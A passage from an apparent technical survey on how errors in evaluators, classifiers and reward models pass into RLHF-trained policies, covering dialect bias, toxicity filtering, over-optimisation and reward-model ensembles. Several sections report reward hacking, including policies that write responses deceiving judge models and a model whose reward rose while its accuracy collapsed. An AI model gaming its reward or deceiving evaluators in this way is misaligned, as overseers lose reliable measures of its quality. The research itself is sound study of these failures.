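With p = 0.80 and e = 0.2, this gives 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.68. The preference is weaker, but its direction is unchanged, as it is for any e below 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. The developer can still find the right direction with more labels. Close pairs need about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many, or 2.8 times as many here.

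Suppose instead that the evaluator flips no labels but subtracts one logit (one unit of log-odds) from the score of any response in a particular dialect. If two responses are equally good, one in the dialect and one in standard English, each should be chosen half the time. Instead, the standard English response is chosen with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.73, and the reward model learns to score it one logit higher because of dialect alone. The standard error of the 73% figure is about 4 percentage points after 100 such labels and about 0.4 after 10,000, so collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards 50%.

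The table compares the two kinds of error for pairs with different true preferences.

| True preference for the dialect response | After 20% random flips | After a one-logit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Random flips distort clear preferences the most, since no recorded preference can exceed 0.80 when e = 0.2. The penalty reverses any true preference for the dialect response that is between 0.50 and 0.73, so it distorts close preferences the most.

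*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) extends this to errors that affect only some of the labels. If a share f of the labels comes from affected raters, and the error shifts those raters' preference by δ, the average preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even preference between two responses becomes 53 to 47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. The paper is about people whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions, and it offers an analysis without an experiment.

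Their analysis also separates bias from correlation. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, by the same calculation as for the effective number of votes. Correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change its size, which is three points whether the correlation is 0 or 0.2. When one classifier labels everything, there are no unaffected raters to dilute its bias, so f is 1 on every pair where the penalised feature differs.

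### What hard labels do to a small bias

The 73-to-27 split assumes soft labels, or labels drawn at random with those odds. But a classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time. If the developer turns its scores into hard labels, the standard response wins every pair of equally good responses, and the split becomes 100 to 0. Even a penalty of 0.1 logits would have this effect. A margin helps only if it is wider than the penalty. Training on hard labels can also push the gap in the reward model's scores past 1.

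Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 with a number such as 0.9, would cap the gap at log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. That is still more than twice the evaluator's own bias, and in the same direction. Smoothing treats every label as possibly containing random error, so it cannot remove a consistent penalty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related problem, in which a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly reached zero training loss and learned surface patterns.

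Real responses differ in quality, which softens the effect of hard labels but makes the bias harder to notice. Suppose the true quality difference between a dialect response and a standard one is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 logits. A one-logit penalty on the dialect response changes the label only when that response is better by less than one logit, which happens in 19% of pairs. The dialect response then wins 31% of the time instead of 50%. An evaluator that flips 19% of labels at random has the same accuracy, 81%, but the dialect response still wins half the time.

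The penalty would be even harder to detect from overall accuracy. If only 1% of a dataset's pairs compare the dialect with standard English, the penalty adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

### When the penalty cancels

The one-logit penalty cancels when both responses are in the dialect, just as a baseline difference between languages does:

(q₁ − 1) − (q₂ − 1) = q₁ − q₂

The label is then correct, and the reward model learns nothing about dialect from the pair. A developer whose policy always answers in one dialect could therefore use a biased classifier without passing much of its bias on to the reward model.

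A threshold prevents this cancellation. Suppose two dialect responses have true toxicity probabilities of 0.23 and 0.43, so both should pass a gate that rejects scores above 0.5. If the classifier overestimates the log-odds of toxicity by 1 for each response, their scores rise to 0.45 and 0.67 and the gate rejects the second, even though the difference in log-odds is still 0.9. The same error affects the safe-or-unsafe labels in the cost model of Safe RLHF, because they depend on each response's own score.

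The penalty also fails to cancel when only one response receives it, for example when a policy writes an answer in the user's dialect and a refusal in standard English. The evaluator penalises only the answer, which pushes the reward model towards scoring refusals higher.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

Random errors have about the effect the formula predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on graded labels, which record how much better one response is than the other. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them corrupted at random and 75.7% with half. With entirely random labels it was 53.2%, close to guessing. Safety pairs were the most robust. As corruption rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy on them fell only from 88.5% to 87.8%, while accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 72.2% to 61.9%.

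In the same experiment, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every level of systematic error. This does not establish that all systematic error is harmless, because the experiment tested only calibration errors that shifted labels along the rating scale. It did not test a penalty on a dialect or another feature of the text. An average over a general benchmark would also be a poor way to detect a penalty that matters in only a few pairs.

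*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that randomly flipping labels left accuracy unchanged up to a point, and examined the reward models' confidence to explain this. The formula suggests an explanation, since flips shrink the gap between two rewards well before they change its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign.

A uniform flip rate is a simplification, because evaluators make more mistakes when responses are similar in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by setting the chance of a correct label to sigmoid(β × Δr), where Δr is the true difference in reward and β controls label quality (this is not the β of the KL penalty). With β = 1, the label is right 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3.

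Errors of this kind do little harm to a Bradley–Terry reward model, which infers the quality gap between two responses from how often the better one loses. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise drawn from the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels simply require more comparisons.

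Random error becomes harmful if it exceeds 50% in some part of the data, because the worse response is then labelled as preferred more often than not. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences noticeably hurt the reward model, and flipping all their labels improved it, so more than half of those labels were probably wrong.

### From toxicity classifiers to text generators

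The most direct evidence that a classifier's bias reaches another model comes from text generators without a reward model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) compared four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on the ratings in Civil Comments. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, used a second model to steer each word during generation. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic, which is best-of-n selection with a toxicity score as the reward.

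All four produced less toxic text, but they reduced the quality of other text unequally. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's strength, this ratio climbed to almost 400. Settings this extreme badly damage the model in any dialect, so the upward trend is more informative than the final figure.

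Crowdworkers saw a similar difference when they compared continuations of 50 prompts from each dialect. They were half as likely to judge GeDi's continuation more on topic than the original model's when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in white-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues blame the ratings, in which harmless dialect and identity words too often count as toxic. Such different methods had the same problem, which supports this explanation. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected ratings, and they acknowledge that some of the damage came from using data about website comments to change how a model handles tweets.

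Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran a similar study at DeepMind, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, and also collected human ratings of toxicity. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, used a separate toxicity classifier to select from up to four outputs, and steered generation with PPLM. The share of toxic prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5 fell from 87% without these measures to 8% with all three.

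People agreed with Perspective that the text had become less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further training against these scores would mainly have taught the model to avoid that word.

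The filtering also affected what the model could write about. Before filtering, it predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 per token. Afterwards, it predicted text about women less well. Its loss also rose more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned tweets.

Human ratings contradicted the automatic scores on dialect, however. Welbl and colleagues gave the model tweets in both dialects to continue, before and after the strictest filtering of its training data:

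| Measure and dialect of the prompt | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a continuation above 0.5 on Perspective, African American English | 72% | 22% |
| The same, white-aligned English | 59% | 14% |
| Average human toxicity rating, African American English | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| The same, white-aligned English | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored text generated after African American English prompts as more toxic both times, while human raters found no clear difference. Each human figure is based on 100 samples, with a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the raters could have missed a small gap. Still, much of the gap in Perspective's scores probably came from Perspective itself. The classifier that supplies the training signal can therefore cause a real problem in the model, and can also make an evaluation show a problem that the model doesn't have.

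Welbl and colleagues also show that a strongly biased filter may barely change a model's loss. If a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's outputs, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −log(ε) / n per token. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 0.023. The limit applies even to a classifier that rejects every mention of a female actor.

### Dialect in reward models

Mire and colleagues tested 17 popular reward models, some of them trained with DPO, for a dialect penalty. They translated 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench into African American Language, using grammar and pronunciation rules that speakers of the dialect had approved.

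All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a response that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

That test used translations of the prompt and both responses, so a constant penalty on the dialect would have cancelled out. The lower accuracy means the models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones in African American Language. To measure the penalty itself, Mire and colleagues compared each response's score with the score of its translation. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models also scored mainstream responses higher when the prompt was in African American Language,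 so they would reward a policy for switching out of the user's dialect.

The result was different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues collected 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, each in a mainstream English and an African American Language version. Six models scored the mainstream English versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

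Neither test is decisive. The tweets had no prompts and don't look much like chatbot answers, so reward models may score them erratically. The translations are closer to a reward model's normal input, but speakers rated the naturalness of the pronunciation rules at only 3 out of 5, and one translated response contains the spelling "uploat", so some of the apparent penalty on dialect could be a penalty on misspelling. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally penalise it.

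The study also does not establish what caused either effect. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets behind these models, which could explain the lower accuracy even if no labels were wrong. People chose some of the correct answers in RewardBench, while others rest on the assumption that a stronger model wrote the better response.

### Political lean from labels about facts

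A reward model can acquire a bias even when its labels are right. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The labels came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by language models. No classifier scored the pairs. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model with public training data, on each dataset.

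Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average reward. The lean usually grew with model size. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

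Political content in the training data cannot easily explain this. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets touched on politics, and the researchers removed those items before training. They also tested whether style was responsible, for instance if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, by training a simple model on the same data using only three-word sequences. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the machine-written facts, but not on the other three datasets. Style is therefore an unlikely explanation in most cases, although a three-word model would miss subtler differences in tone.

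GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the left-leaning ones may have been closer to how a language model normally writes. Some of them may also have been more accurate, particularly on climate. Accuracy could not explain the result on labour unions, where the disagreement is mostly about values.

The lean could come from the model the reward model was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models gave more reward to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The original language models' word probabilities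 already differed in the same way.

Preference data reduced this inherited difference but did not always remove it. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs.

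A developer who finds a bias in a reward model therefore cannot assume that the evaluator put it there, and needs to run the same test on the starting model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) measures gender and ethnic preferences in three reward models that score images and in CLIP, the model all three started from, and links the reward models' biases to the human preference data.

### Tracing biases to the training data

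In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined reward models together with their training data. They chose five features that can make a response look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote responses to add one feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so the same model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers tested four reward models built on Gemma or Llama, all trained on the Skywork preference collection.

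The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with lists 89.5% of the time. The preference for lists was the least worrying, because people preferred lists about as often.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the response with list formatting won in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had it. The response with jargon won in 54.4% of the equivalent pairs. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in their data.

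A reward model's win rate can be far above the 54.4% in its training data even if the model has not amplified the imbalance. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of only log(0.544 / 0.456), or 0.18, but the test counts how often the version with the feature scores higher, regardless of the margin. A reward model that had learned a gap of exactly 0.18 would score the version with jargon higher in every pair that was otherwise identical. To show amplification, the researchers would have to compare the size of the reward gaps. They also did not remove the imbalance and retrain from the start, so the link to the training data is a correlation.

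Their correction shows that new labels can change these preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then mixed the edited pairs with ordinary conversations and trained the reward models further.

| Disagreement with people | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
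| List formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Agreement with the user | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The correction increased disagreement for lists and for answers that agreed with the user. The reward models' preference for lists had already matched people's, and they had chosen answers that agreed with the user less often than people did. Labels that always penalise a feature introduce a new systematic error when people sometimes prefer that feature.

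### Who made the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human, but the collection combines several datasets, some of them partly synthetic. Few of these experiments used labels from a classifier at all:

| Study | Source of the labels or scores | Model that learned from them |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Crowdworkers' toxicity ratings, mostly through classifiers | Text generator |
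| Welbl and colleagues | Perspective and other toxicity classifiers | Text generator |
| Mire and colleagues | Mixed, different for each model | 17 reward models |
| Fulay and colleagues | Collections of facts, and human preferences for the public models | Reward models |
| Christian and colleagues | Two large mixed preference collections | Reward models |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Mixed preference collection | Four reward models |

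The two classifier studies used neither preference pairs nor a reward model, and the reward model studies did not measure the labellers' errors.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the whole process in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They deliberately biased three evaluators, used them to label pairs, and trained policies on the labels with DPO. One evaluator was a sentiment classifier that favoured the first-listed text when two scores were close. The other two were versions of a small Qwen judge, one that favoured longer summaries and one that favoured text it would be likely to generate. In the main experiments, 20% of the labels came from a more reliable source, either a stronger classifier or a Claude model. The comparison policy was trained only on reliable labels.

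| Task | Bias in the evaluator | Agreement with reliable labels | Win rate before DPO | After DPO, mostly biased labels | After DPO, reliable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | First-listed text | 63.0% | 50.0% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer text | 63.1% | 48.8% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Text like its own | 67.1% | 52.5% | 53.8% | 58.9% |

The stronger classifier judged the film reviews, and a GPT model not used in training judged the other two tasks. The opponents also differed, so the rows cannot be compared with each other. Within each row, biased labels lowered the policy's score by 5 to 7 points, which in dialogue was most of the possible gain.

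The film-review result fits the arithmetic. A preference for the first-listed text behaves like random error if the order is unrelated to quality, and it affects only close pairs. The policy still learned most of what it could have learned from reliable labels. The preference for longer summaries is a systematic error, and adding reliable labels reduced its effect only slowly. Raising their share from 5% to 30% increased the win rate from 69.5% to 72.9%, still more than 4 points below that of the policy trained only on reliable labels.

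DPO has no separate reward model, so this experiment skips the reward-modelling step. A win rate also combines every effect of the labels, so it does not measure how strongly the policy came to favour length. Because the researchers chose the biases, the results are weak evidence of how large such effects are with an ordinary toxicity classifier.

Two studies cover the missing step, but they use LLM judges instead of classifiers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared responses under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. Sycophancy received a positive weight, so the instruction had not kept the preference for sycophancy out of the reward.

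*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a small judge trained on GPT-4's labels and written feedback ranked GPT-4's own responses too highly, even when it was trained only on examples that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had labelled the same way. The labels alone therefore cannot explain the bias, and some of it may have come from the written feedback.

No published experiment appears to follow the errors of a toxicity, bias or factuality classifier through preference labels and into a separate reward model. Such an experiment would first measure how much the classifier penalises some feature, such as a dialect. The classifier and a group of reliable human raters would then label the same pairs, and the researchers would train one reward model on each set of labels, using the same starting model and settings. To separate the effect of bias from that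 of noise, they would train a third reward model on the human labels after randomly flipping as many of them as the classifier and the raters disagreed on.

If the classifier's penalty is one logit and the labels are soft, the dialect gap should be about 1 larger in the reward model trained on the classifier's labels than in the other two reward models. Hard labels could make the gap even larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

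## Optimising against a reward with inherited errors

An error that barely affects a reward model's accuracy can have a large effect on the policy. Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, and badly overrated ones may be rare among them. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both search for responses with high rewards, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

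Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a pattern that the reward model overrates so badly that the response scores higher than every normal one. The error hardly matters if the policy writes one response per prompt. But best-of-n selection picks a response with the pattern whenever at least one of the n responses contains it. This happens for 6% of prompts at n = 64, 63% at n = 1,000 and nearly all of them at n = 10,000.

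Ordinary noise causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the quality of the responses and the reward model's errors are unrelated, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of a high reward is real in this case:

expected quality = reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

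The fraction here is one half. The highest of 64 rewards averages about 3.3, so the reward model overrates the chosen response by about 1.7 on average, even though its errors average zero over all responses. The chosen response's quality also averages about 1.7, while the quality of the best of the 64 responses averages 2.3.

Under these assumptions, a wider search always improves quality, but by less than the reward increases. In practice, optimising too far can reduce quality. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a policy against each one. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's reward kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

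Under best-of-n selection, the gold reward closely followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The reward therefore peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b log d). Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. The gold model always labelled its higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no errors by its standard. A policy can therefore over-optimise even a reward model that has inherited no errors from its evaluator.

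Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

### Conservative ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models could prevent over-optimisation. Their five models started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of them.

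They compared the plain mean of the five rewards with two conservative rules. One takes the lowest reward, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Here is how the rules would treat three invented responses:

| Response | Five rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Poor answer that fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
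| Poor answer that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the first, and both conservative rules correct this. All three rules choose the third response.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The conservative rules prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but the mean did not prevent it with noisy labels.

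Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, their variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy that maximised the mean had evidently been exploiting errors in individual models.

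### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of T5, a text model from Google, with different random seeds, and then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles built from a single pretrained copy with ensembles built from different copies.

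All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. But when the largest ones chose the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs agreed only 40% of the time, and two from the same run 57%. The preference data had not determined how the models would score new responses.

The next table gives the win rates of best-of-n selection over the policy's ordinary responses, using the largest reward models and the mean reward. A still larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences, judged the comparisons.

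| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

These gains are useful but much smaller than those in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The conservative rules did no better than the mean here, except for a slight advantage with the smallest reward models on summaries.

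In reinforcement learning, the ensembles raised the peak and delayed the fall. These are the judge's average rewards for helpful dialogue when the policy trained against the smallest reward models:

| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
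| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With larger reward models, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no such fall according to this judge. PaLM 2, a separate judge that was not trained on the preference data, detected more over-optimisation.

The policies' answers also changed in ways that no ensemble prevented. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once a policy moves far from the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

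A third task used an ensemble of entailment classifiers, also built on T5, to reward news summaries that followed from the original article. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every classifier rewarded these changes, so the ensemble improved only slightly on a single classifier, and varying the pretraining had little effect.

The classifiers may have been right. A short, vague summary is more likely to follow from an article than a detailed one, for the same reason that factuality rewards can favour brevity, so even five perfect entailment classifiers would encourage vague summaries. The remedy is to reward informativeness, which combining more entailment classifiers cannot do.

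### Why the two papers differ

The type of ensemble cannot explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues used members with the same pretraining, the design that Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker.

A more likely reason is that the papers defined errors differently. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model to measure quality, so if it and the five smaller models all overrated lists, a policy that wrote more lists would appear to have improved. The errors they added to the labels were also random, so they would not have consistently led the reward models to overrate any particular feature. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and examined the policies' outputs directly, which let them find faults that all the reward models had missed.

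They also point out that they trained the policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty weight. Coste and colleagues instead measured reward and KL divergence during training, when the policy may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that KL divergence.

More recent work has not eliminated overoptimisation. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trained a reward model with eight parallel components and merged them into one, which avoids having to run an ensemble. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that used more of the components generally earned higher gold rewards than ensembles of four reward models combined by the mean or either conservative rule. Their gold rewards still declined after peaking, even with the KL weight of 0.01 that had been enough to prevent this decline with Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles.

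### Disagreement and shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse mathematically which errors an ensemble removes. They model each evaluator's score as the sum of the response's quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. The offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which one scores highest.

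The error has a shared part c, which is the same for every evaluator, and an individual part u. If J evaluators are equally accurate and the parts are independent, then

error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the variance of the evaluators' scores around their mean. Suppose there are five evaluators and each has an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the mean has an error variance of 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If they make identical errors, the mean has an error variance of 1 and the disagreement is 0. An ensemble of this kind is therefore least reliable when its members always agree.

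A developer cannot find an error that every evaluator shares from the scores alone. Suppose every evaluator gives a policy's lists 8 and its other responses 6. These scores could mean that lists are better by 2 points, or that all the responses deserve a 7 and every evaluator overrates lists by 1 and underrates the rest by 1.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Let h be any amount that varies across responses and averages zero over them. If h is added to each response's quality and subtracted from every evaluator's error on that response, every score and every measure of disagreement stays the same, but the shared error changes. A method such as CARE, which tries to separate quality from shared bias, must therefore make assumptions about the structure of the errors.

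### How much error a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far the ensemble can overrate the response it selects. If the error of the mean reward has variance v and the search covers K responses, then, leaving out the prompt's offset,

expected overstatement ≤ sqrt(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof begins with the fact that the selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K responses, z₁ to z_K. For any positive number t,

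E[max z] ≤ (1/t) × log( Σ E[exp(t z_k)] ) ≤ (log K) / t + tv / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = sqrt(2 log K / v), and substituting that value gives the bound.

The table applies the bound to K = 64, with an error variance of 1 for each evaluator. With five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, the shared variance is 0.4 and the individual variance is 0.6, so v = 0.4 + 0.6 / 5 = 0.52, which is 1 divided by the effective number of votes. The last two columns give the expected results if quality and error follow the normal distributions from the earlier example.

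| Evaluators | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Five, correlation 0.4 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Five, independent | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Five independent evaluators do better than any number of evaluators with a correlation of 0.4. The bound grows slowly with the number of responses searched, rising by only 29% from 64 to 1,024.

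That result depends on three assumptions. The evaluators' scores must be on a common scale, their errors must average zero over the responses to a prompt, apart from the offset, and large errors must be no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish the third assumption, because a pattern that causes large errors but appears only once in 1,000 responses may be missing from the sample. The errors on different responses do not have to be independent.

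The responses must also come from the distribution for which these conditions hold. Best-of-n selection from a fixed policy can meet this requirement. In reinforcement learning, the policy may move towards responses on which the errors no longer average to zero. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover this case.

A test of the ensembles with real reward models used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and at least one was correct for 37% of the problems. Selecting the solution with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, which was identified on separate data. The minimum and the variance penalty both reached 10.8%, too small a difference from the mean to be meaningful. The ensemble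 also overrated its selections less than single models did on average, but it still selected a wrong solution for most of the problems that had a correct one.

### Measuring quality from outside the ensemble

To estimate the shared error, a developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Any errors in that measure will look like errors that all the evaluators share. If the outside measure underrates a response by 1, every evaluator appears to overrate that response by an extra 1. If the outside measure has an error variance of τ², the developer would estimate the shared error variance as v + τ² instead of v.

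Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two outside measures. For each response, the developer subtracts each measure separately from the ensemble's mean reward. The covariance between the two differences, over many responses to the same prompt, equals v if the two measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. In a simulation where v was 0.625, adding noise with a variance of 1 to each measure raised the estimate from a single measure to 1.626, while the estimate from two measures was 0.623.

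The condition is difficult to meet outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible outside measures. The models' rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Two measures based on different methods, such as an exact check and a separate judge, are more credible, but most open-ended questions have no exact check.

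A stronger judge may also share the ensemble's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies to maximise the small judges' scores. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the policies earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b by writing responses that deceived it. The same responses deceived GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

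Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using an evaluator's confidence in each answer as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed during longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators based on different models gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed. The Qwen model had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. Even a few reliable answers can help during training.

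Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the correct answers to some prompts. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10% of prompts and declined only slightly with answers to 1%. Mathematics is a favourable case because a known answer shows whether a response is correct, so the experiment does not establish that 1% would be enough for toxicity or social bias.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

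Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, treat each reward model as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure could produce. They prove that as a reward ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained directly on r̄, the average reward over all those possible models.

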